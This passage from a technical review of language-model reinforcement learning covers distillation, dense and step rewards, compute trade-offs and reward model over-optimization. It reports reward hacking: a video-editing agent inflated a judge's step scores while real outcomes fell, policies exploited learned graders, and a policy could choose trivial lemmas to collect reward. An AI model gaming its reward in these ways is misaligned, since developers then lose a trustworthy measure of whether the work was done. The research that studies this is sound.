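Another option is to divide a theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it, and give each lemma its own pass-or-fail reward. A rollout that proves three lemmas out of four then scores higher than one that proves none. Somebody has to choose the lemmas in advance, because a policy that chose its own could collect rewards for proving trivial ones. The lemmas also have to be true and no harder to prove than the theorem.

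## The case for token-by-token teaching in place of a score

Most of the methods above reduce an error report to a number. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) argues that this number is the main bottleneck. One of its examples is a Python error report that identifies a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it.

Language models can read such reports. A better-informed model, the teacher, can give its own probability for every token in a rollout. The policy, called the student, then moves towards those probabilities. This gives every token a target, even if every rollout in the group failed.

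### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student learns to copy text that a teacher wrote. It therefore gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation uses the student's own attempts instead:

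1. The student samples a rollout, and the software records the probability of each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the same text and returns the probability it would have given each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The software computes an advantage for each token from the two probabilities.
4. The software uses these advantages in an ordinary policy-gradient update.

The advantage is

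Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π_T is the teacher and π is the student. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, it equals minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between student and teacher. This divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so the update shrinks the gap between them.

Take the earlier algebra problem, where the student expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 instead of 6x − 14. With hypothetical probabilities, the three tokens might score as follows:

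| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| − | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |

The update strongly discourages the 7 and has little effect on the other two tokens. Suppose 14 is a single token, and the student gives it the remaining probability of 0.40 while the teacher gives it 0.97. Writing 14 would then have earned +0.89, and the divergence at this position is 0.60 × 3.00 − 0.40 × 0.89, or about 1.44.

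The solution's last line, "So x = 7", gets almost no penalty, because it follows from the faulty line and the teacher would probably have written it too. Thinking Machines Lab saw this in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens where the student began to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not to the wrong final answer. The penalty therefore falls where the error began. But the method scores each token without regard to what it leads to later, and the update doesn't check whether the answer is right.

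### What the savings are measured against

Thinking Machines Lab reports large savings from three comparisons, each with a different baseline:

| Saving | What distillation achieved | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 30 times less compute | Raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 | Fine-tuning on teacher-written answers to about 2 million prompts, an extrapolation from 400,000 |
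| About 10 times fewer GPU hours | 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 hours | Reinforcement learning, which reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours, according to the Qwen team |
| 50 to 100 times less compute | Matched a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, in 7 to 10 times fewer updates | The reinforcement learning run that produced that teacher |

In the first row, the saving is 9-fold if the teacher-written answers already exist and 30-fold if the teacher has to generate them.

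The last figure is the most striking, but it leaves out the training that reinforcement learning needed to find the policy that distillation copied. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to the one it finds. The saving is therefore real for a developer who already has a good teacher or can use one teacher for many students, but it doesn't show that distillation could have replaced the search.

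Token-by-token feedback from a teacher carries a lot of information. In another experiment, the student trained on 5,120 rollouts for a single mathematics problem and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024.

### The same model as its own teacher

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use. Self-distillation avoids the problem by using one model in both roles and showing the teacher something the student didn't have. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher's prompt contains the question, any correct solution from the same group of rollouts, and the error report if the attempt failed. The model then rescores the original attempt with this prompt in front of it. The advantage has the same form as before:

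Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here f is the extra information. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding that feedback to the prompt changed the model's probabilities mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. The full method computes an advantage for each of the student's 100 most likely tokens at every position, plus one for all the remaining tokens together.

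Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with only a quarter as many generations. However, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the model was trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, with half the tests held back during training. The result therefore shows how well the model learned those problems, but is little evidence of how it would do on new ones. On science questions and tool use, where the test questions were new, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Those tasks gave no error reports, so the teacher was given only successful attempts.

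The gain on code came partly from the extra information and partly from scoring tokens separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per rollout, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less. After 60 updates, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the error reports, 42.6% when the teacher saw only correct solutions, and 48.3% when the teacher saw both.

The method also depends on a model that can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. But a large model doesn't guarantee that feedback will help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested the method on GPU kernels with a 120-billion-parameter model and reports a score of 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it.

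The best evidence that a model can learn from feedback before its first success comes from nine LiveCodeBench problems that the model almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on each problem separately while it was still trying to solve it. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. A pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model nothing before its first success. The teacher could rarely solve these problems at the start either, so the student wasn't just copying a solution the teacher already had.

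### Spending the outcome reward on a larger model

Developers often have only a limited supply of problems with checkable answers, and usually spend them on the model they plan to release. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, propose spending them on a larger model, which is more likely to find good solutions, and then teaching the smaller one token by token. Their procedure has four stages:

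1. Train the large model with GRPO.
2. Train the small model to match the large model's probabilities on solutions that the large model wrote.
3. Switch to on-policy distillation, using the small model's own attempts.
4. If any problems are left over, train the small model on them with GRPO.

The second stage is there because a small model's first attempts may look so unlike the teacher's that the advantages become extreme and noisy. Here are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, without the optional fourth stage:

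| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Stages 2 and 3, teacher without GRPO | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Teacher with GRPO, stage 2 only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Teacher with GRPO, stage 3 only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Teacher with GRPO, both stages | 79.3% | 25.2% |

A larger teacher helped only after it had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The same ordering held for a Llama model on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, where the full transfer beat direct GRPO by 3.3 and 3.8 points on two benchmarks. The comparison fixes the number of checkable problems but not the compute, and GRPO takes much more compute on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

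The outcome reward still helped the student afterwards. In a separate run with half the problems held back for the fourth stage, GRPO on those problems raised the student's MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Repeating the old problems instead raised it by only 0.3 points.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation

On-policy distillation has the machinery of reinforcement learning: the student makes its own attempts, each token gets an advantage, and a policy-gradient update follows. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that the objective also has the same form. For any reference model π_ref, minimizing the divergence from the teacher is the same as maximizing

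E( log( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term acts as a reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. The reference model cancels out, so it can be any model.

But the policy that scores highest on this objective is an exact copy of the teacher, including its mistakes. With a fixed teacher and no outcome reward, the method is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning, even though the student practises on its own attempts. SDPO is closer to reinforcement learning, because the result of running the code changes what the student learns, and the teacher improves along with the student. But Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the success rate. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped their smallest model and slightly hurt the larger ones. Self-distillation becomes more like imitation if the teacher sees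 a reference solution from a dataset instead of the result of running the code.

### The teacher as a ceiling

A student that learns by copying usually performs worse than its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. When the models answered without a separate reasoning phase, these students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's accuracy. The students' earlier abilities also set a limit. In all 27 comparisons, a trained student's accuracy in one attempt stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training.

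In the same experiments, when the models reasoned at length before answering, the students often stopped reaching the end of their reasoning. An outcome reward would at least have penalized this. The share of the smallest student's training responses that finished reasoning fell from 58% in the first five updates to 11% in the next five. In a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave the end-of-reasoning token a probability above about one in ten million, so nothing pushed the student to stop.

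A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the highest-scoring teacher taught the least, because its reasoning was too different from the student's. Students learned quickly from weaker teachers but soon levelled off. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that even a compatible teacher with higher scores helps only if it has abilities the student hasn't already seen in training.

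A student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward term in their formula by a factor λ. When λ is above 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. Suppose the reference model chooses the better of two answers half the time and the teacher chooses it 80% of the time. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and with λ = 1.5 the student's target is 4^1.5, or 8:1, which is 89%. A student trained this way outperformed its teachers in mathematics and code. Those teachers were copies of the student that had been through reinforcement learning, so the direction was probably good. The formula would also exaggerate any bad habit the teacher had picked up.

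### Acting on knowledge the student doesn't have

Self-distillation has a different problem, which is that the teacher's extra information makes it express less doubt. A student that copies this confidence may stop checking its work while still needing to. Kim and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model answering mathematics problems used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per answer without help, and 8.8 times when it could see a full solution. SDPO with full solutions lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. To test whether losing these words caused the drop, Kim and colleagues penalized them during ordinary GRPO, and scores also fell, though by less.

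*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues mathematically that a student can't match a teacher whose choices depend on information the student never sees. Under one common form of the loss, the best the student can do is learn the average of what the teacher would do across all the possibilities. Suppose that, from what the student sees, an answer is equally likely to be 3 or 5. The teacher has the answer, so it always writes the right number immediately. The student learns to write 3 or 5 at random, also immediately, when it should have worked out the answer first.

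This harm may stay hidden if the tasks are narrow. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry questions on which SDPO did well were of only six main types. In their own experiments, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems while making its answers much shorter, but it began to fall behind GRPO at 512. Even with the full training set, it did worse on new problems than the untrained model.

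Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, cites an experiment in which self-distillation raised the success rate in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the success rate within 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Robert and Qader conclude that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student could work that information out for itself at test time. By that rule, the final answer is the worst thing to show a teacher, and hints, corrections of specific errors and execution feedback are the best. They call this ranking only partly supported, and it doesn't always hold. In Zhao and colleagues' video-editing experiments, showing the teacher reference answers made little difference, while suggestions for each turn made performance collapse. The rule fits the division-by-zero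 report, since a student can learn to spot an unguarded division by reading its own code.

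## Whether denser rewards repay their cost

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections gave each method the same number of updates, so they don't account for the extra computation that denser rewards require, such as for PRIME's trained grader or VinePPO's continuations. A developer with a fixed amount of computation could instead use that extra computation for more updates with the outcome reward alone.

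### Updates, tokens and hours

A comparison at the same number of updates shows how much a policy gains from each update, while one at the same number of generated tokens also counts text that the software scores and discards. A comparison at equal training time counts GPU hours, which aren't proportional to tokens because a discarded token takes less time than one the policy trains on. A GPU can generate many of the discarded continuations in parallel, and the software computes no gradients for them.

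Singh and colleagues measured all three for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning competition mathematics. Each update used eight answers to each of eight problems. To compute their Monte Carlo reward, they cut an answer at five places and sampled four continuations from each cut. They credited each of the six segments with the change in the share of continuations that succeeded, and added this credit to GRPO's usual advantage.

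If the cuts are evenly spaced, each continuation is half an answer long on average, so 20 continuations add about ten answers' worth of text to the original answer. Continuations then make up about ten elevenths of the tokens, or 91%, which is the share Singh and colleagues recorded. By this arithmetic, the share doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

Within a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates and the Monte Carlo reward allowed 50. The 584 updates took 0.43 GPU hours and the 50 took 0.14. An update with the Monte Carlo reward therefore needed about 12 times as many tokens but only about four times as much time. The ranking of the two methods depends on which quantity is equal:

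| Equal quantity | Accuracy with the Monte Carlo reward, compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

### Cheaper versions of the dense reward

The study consists of 1,668 runs on six Qwen and Llama models. Singh and colleagues chose the main comparisons for each part before running it. With equal token counts, the Monte Carlo reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models.

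They then tried to make the reward cheaper by sampling fewer continuations. The table gives the gap to outcome-only GRPO in 12 new runs per setting:

| Continuations per cut | Updates within the token budget | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 92 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 163 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

A single continuation gives only a pass or a fail for each cut, but this added little noise to the updates compared with other sources. Sampling more continuations per cut therefore made almost no difference.

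The equal-time comparisons in this table stop early, when the dense method uses up its token budget. In another part of the study, with answers of up to 768 tokens, Singh and colleagues trained each dense method for as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use its full token budget. The reward with four continuations still trailed outcome-only GRPO by 3.3 points. A variant that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2 points because the extra text slowed its updates. A variant modelled on VinePPO, with four optimizer steps per batch, trailed by 1.1 points. The reward with one continuation also trailed by 1.1 points, but that gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

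A learned critic doesn't need continuations. The one they tested was a simple regression that predicted the chance of success from the model's internal activations. Over 24 runs, rewarding changes in the prediction barely changed accuracy, while using the prediction as a baseline raised accuracy by 0.7 points. But fitting the critic increased training time by nearly a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points lower, respectively, than training without a critic.

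### Tests on a single batch

Before a full training run, a developer can check whether a dense reward's update points in a direction that should raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues estimated that direction from separate samples and compared the update with it. They compared only the component that reweighting whole answers cannot produce, since that is what a dense reward adds. The cosine similarity averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same direction.

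This similarity was a poor guide to training. In a separate experiment with the same number of updates, adding the Monte Carlo reward with a small weight gave accuracy within three points of outcome-only GRPO. A large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, although the similarity stayed above 0.96 throughout. The model's outputs became more random and moved far from the original policy, which suggests that training pushed too hard in a locally correct direction.

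A second test also accounts for noise and token use. By this test, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. If the per-token ratio held throughout training, 12.25 million tokens with the dense reward would achieve what outcome-only GRPO achieves with about 1.8 million. The predicted accuracy was therefore 27.5%, but the model reached 26.3%. The test ranked the Monte Carlo rewards correctly, but it overestimated accuracy for all five rewards that Singh and colleagues checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. These errors are small compared with a 14-point deficit, but they are as large as the gains that developers hope to detect.

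### Spending the computation on better problems

Prompt selection uses computation to choose which problems the policy trains on. For each update, a filter draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the policy's success rate on each. This requires one pass over the prompts and no text generation. The filter keeps the six problems with predicted rates closest to 50%, plus two at random.

Choosing problems this way raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.8 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model when each method used the same number of tokens. When each method ran for the same amount of time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains appeared again in new runs and on 1,543 problems that Singh and colleagues had not used before. Picking at random from the same 24 candidates gave no clear gain, so the benefit came from which problems were chosen. Dynamic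 sampling, which generates whole groups before discarding them, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the same number of tokens.

The other four models showed no clear gain on the same pool of problems. Singh and colleagues proposed that selection helps when the policy would fail more than half the candidate problems, because the filter then shifts training towards easier ones. Five of six planned tests supported this explanation. In the most direct tests, the filter targeted problems with a predicted success rate of 25%, and the gain disappeared on both models.

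Even the successful filter mostly made learning faster. On the smaller model, its lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training continued to twice the original budget. Doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO raised that model's accuracy by as much as the filter did. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, keeping the doubled rate constant lowered accuracy by about three points, but starting at the doubled rate and decaying it to zero brought outcome-only GRPO within half a point of the filter. A small gain from any new reward may therefore mean only that the baseline was learning too slowly.

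These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, answering mathematics problems in at most 768 tokens. In the main experiment, the limit was 380 tokens and 73% of the first answers reached it, so in every run the model was partly learning to finish in time. With the 768-token limit, the four-continuation reward trailed by 6.6 points at equal tokens, compared with 14.3 points with the 380-token limit. VinePPO itself sampled more continuations than the variant modelled on it, and sampled them from every reasoning step. On longer tasks, continuations would take no fewer tokens relative to rollouts, but the information in them might be more useful.

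### Step scores for a film editor

Zhao and colleagues' video-editing experiments include a much longer task. Their agent had to choose shots for a film trailer, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions. They call the last task Fine Cut. They trained the agent on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six others.

Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model score each turn as −1, 0 or 1 three times, then averaged the scores to get the step reward. They compared each turn's reward with those for the same turn number in other rollouts and added the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. One version kept this weight for all 50 updates, while the other reduced it after update 20 until it reached zero at update 30.

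| Task | Average turns before training | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed step reward | Decaying step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 22 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 15 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 22 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 87 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

With the fixed weight, the agent learned to score well with the judge, which gave credit for gathering useful evidence. The step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome scores fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. With the fixed weight, 44% of rollouts hit a limit before they finished, compared with 6% with the decaying weight.

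Zhao and colleagues suggest that step rewards helped most on Fine Cut because its rollouts mix good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative, compared with 55% and 9% of its turns when choosing shots. A single advantage for the whole rollout must therefore give many turns the wrong credit. This explanation is plausible, but the same judge supplied both the ratings and the rewards. Fine Cut also had the lowest starting score and the longest rollouts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

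It also doesn't establish how much more compute denser rewards require. All the methods received the same number of updates, but the agent trained with decaying step rewards took more turns per rollout, and the judge needed three calls for every ten turns, or 18 for a 60-turn rollout. Each method had only one training run, so some of the Fine Cut gain may be luck.

Self-distillation did worst. With reference answers in the teacher's prompt, the overall score was 0.277, compared with 0.284 before training. With suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the agent's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. These runs had much less data because they used one rollout per task, while the others used eight. But a shortage of data doesn't explain the fall to 0.044, since the untrained model scored far higher.

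### Grades that cost almost nothing

A denser reward can also come from a check that the software already runs. Zhou and colleagues scored their shop assistant by the share of database fields it set correctly. On held-out tasks, one update with this graded score raised that share from 0.522 to 0.563, while one update with a pass-or-fail score lowered it to 0.484. With a three-level score, the share reached 0.560. Rewards differed within 65% of groups under pass-or-fail scoring and 90% under the graded scores.

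Their later experiments help explain why concentrating this credit on a few turns did harm. On a second benchmark, they kept the total credit in each rollout fixed and varied only the number of turns that shared it. Putting it all on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. Spreading it over about three turns lowered success by 1.7 points, and spreading it over every tool call eliminated the loss. A successful rollout in the shop takes five to eight calls in sequence, such as looking up the customer and the order before making an exchange. The database changes only at the end, so a reward for visible progress gives the earlier steps no credit.

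In a toy environment, concentrating credit helped only when the checker could grade about 80% of the necessary steps. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it could grade about 15% of them in the shop and 40% in the second benchmark. A good judge of individual turns might do better than a database check because it could also credit the lookups.

Zhou and colleagues stopped all their comparisons on real models after one update, so the results don't show whether the graded score would still lead after hundreds. The measurements are also noisy, and retesting the same trained models changed some scores by more than 0.1, although they reduced this problem by testing competing versions in the same batch.

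### The ten-point gap on school mathematics

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report a larger advantage for a denser reward. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with five rollouts per problem for 580 steps. Their process reward is the share of an answer's steps that match calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for too many steps. This reward is denser in that it gives partial credit, but every token in an answer still receives the same score.

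| Weight on process reward | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the weight of the process reward across the four settings that used it, which is better evidence than a single pair of runs. The dip at a weight of 0.1 is harder to explain. GRPO gives even a small process reward full influence when the final answers in a group are all right or all wrong, as in the Dark Room collapses, but that alone wouldn't make the mixture worse than either reward by itself. Palandye and colleagues ran each setting once, so the dip may be due to chance.

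The process reward also didn't produce better reasoning. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. According to the paper's abstract, however, process rewards improved step validity. The process-only solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. With the process reward, the model apparently learned to write useful calculations, along with many unnecessary or inconsistent ones.

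### Horizon or all-fail groups

These results differ, perhaps because denser rewards help on long tasks, where a final score gives little information about each step, or perhaps because they help when many groups contain only failures. The table also includes an experiment by Pu and colleagues, who replaced their AppWorld agent's pass-or-fail reward with the share of tests passed.

| Study | Length of a rollout | Starting success or score | Source of dense signal | Held equal | Effect of dense signal |
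|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 380 tokens | About 26% after 50 updates | Continuations by the policy | Tokens | −14.3 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, Fine Cut | 87 turns | 0.152 | Judge of each turn, decaying weight | Updates | +0.092 |
| Zhao and colleagues, other tasks | 15 to 22 turns | 0.205 to 0.657 | Judge of each turn, decaying weight | Updates | −0.017 to +0.052 |
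| Zhou and colleagues | At least 5 to 8 tool calls | 0.522 | Database fields | One update, same rollouts | +0.079 |
| Palandye and colleagues | Mostly 2 to 8 steps | 33%, answering directly | Reference solutions | Updates | +10.0 points |
| Pu and colleagues | Up to 50 turns | 23% | Share of tests passed | Updates | −1.8 points |

The idea that denser rewards help more on longer tasks fits the video-editing results but not the table as a whole. The ten-point gain came from short word problems, and partial credit didn't help on AppWorld, where rollouts can last dozens of turns.

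The share of all-fail groups explains more. The graded score in the shop gave a usable signal to many groups that would otherwise have had none. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32, and all-fail groups disappeared within about ten training steps, so partial credit had little to add. Their run with groups of eight scored 16.4 points lower, but it also had only a quarter as many rollouts. They never tried partial credit with groups of eight, so they didn't test whether it can replace a larger group.

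All-fail groups can't explain all of the benefit of denser rewards, though. Fine Cut scores were already graded, so exact ties were probably rare. On GSM8K, a policy with a 33% success rate would fail all five attempts about 13% of the time if every problem were equally hard. The true share would be higher because difficulty varies, but it may not be high enough to account for a ten-point gap. Prompt selection also counts against this explanation, because the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting at the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of those settings. Denser rewards also seem not to help when the model is too weak. Zhou and colleagues saw no difference between rewards with a model that completed only 2% of tasks, because even the graded score rarely varied.

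A third explanation is that some dense signals contain new information. The Monte Carlo reward and the critic use only the policy's own attempts and the answer key. Zhao and colleagues added another model's judgement, and Palandye and colleagues added written solutions, so their gains may come as much from better information as from denser rewards. That would make the studies compatible. Estimating rewards from the policy's own samples didn't help enough on short mathematics problems to justify the heavy compute, while outside information, or a finer reading of the verifier that took no extra compute, sometimes helped.

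To decide between these explanations, an experiment would have to vary horizon and starting success rate separately. One environment could offer tasks of 5, 20 and 60 turns, with versions of each that the policy solves 2%, 10% and 50% of the time before training. The policy would train with groups of 8 and 32 attempts per task under four rewards: pass or fail, a graded final score, a score for each turn, and those same scores shuffled among the turns. Each setting would be run several times. Every run would have the same total GPU time, including the judge's, and its own tuned learning rate.

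If the cause is groups in which every attempt fails, the graded final score should provide most of the gain, and the gain should shrink in groups of 32. If the cause is the long horizon, the real turn scores should outperform the shuffled ones by a wider margin on longer tasks, even when the starting success rate is the same. Even a much smaller experiment would help, namely the missing AppWorld run with groups of eight and credit for the share of tests passed.

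## Whether learned rewards still measure the right thing under training

Developers can measure the extra computation a learned grader needs more easily than they can predict whether the grader will stay accurate. The grader may judge the policy's answers well at the start of training and badly by the end, because the policy has begun to write answers unlike any the developers tested.

### What a search for high scores finds

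Suppose a grader ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest score to one kind of worthless answer, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the grader will probably look flawless when tested on one. If the grader is then used to pick the best of 16 answers, it picks a worthless one about 0.2% of the time. With 60,000 answers, it does so 99.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because once the policy samples a worthless answer, that answer's high advantage makes the policy more likely to write it again.

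Random errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both follow a normal distribution. If both average zero, an answer with score s has an average true reward of

s × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer. If the true reward falls during training, there must be another cause, such as a few very large errors or a kind of answer that the grader has never seen.

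### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

They described the true reward R with two formulas, one for picking the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

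R = d(α − βd)

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the grader. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for 60,000. Larger graders and more training data raised the true reward that a policy could reach, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

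The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the problem as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct preference methods and selection among finished answers.

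The newest work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the limit comes from how far the policy may move. When K is large, it comes from the data, and moving further can't help. The useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence.

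Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log M). For the smallest grader, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, versus 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well at 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log M), the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

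### Agreement with labels, and benchmarks

The weakest test of a grader is whether it agrees with labels held out from its training data. Those labels usually cover the same kinds of answers as the training data, so the test may include nothing like what the policy will write later. The test still has some value, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that graders with equal error on held-out data are about equally robust to optimization.

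*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the grader has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. When a question has several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the grader should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green.

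The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 for staying on topic but only 66.3 for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

ProcessBench tests step graders on language models' solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution correct. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that calls every solution correct scores zero.

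*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) tests a grader trained without human labels or answer keys. The grader scored 58.3 on the benchmark's easiest collection and 39.8 on its hardest, while a language model prompted to judge each solution scored 49.8 and 26.6. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may trail the best supervised ones on this benchmark.

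### Benchmark scores as predictions

A benchmark can predict how well a reward model chooses among answers better than it predicts how well the reward model trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The team then used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores predicted poor training results to some extent, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers did worse because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

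In a broader test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gains with another reward model that they treated as ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4, and for some language models it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training run.

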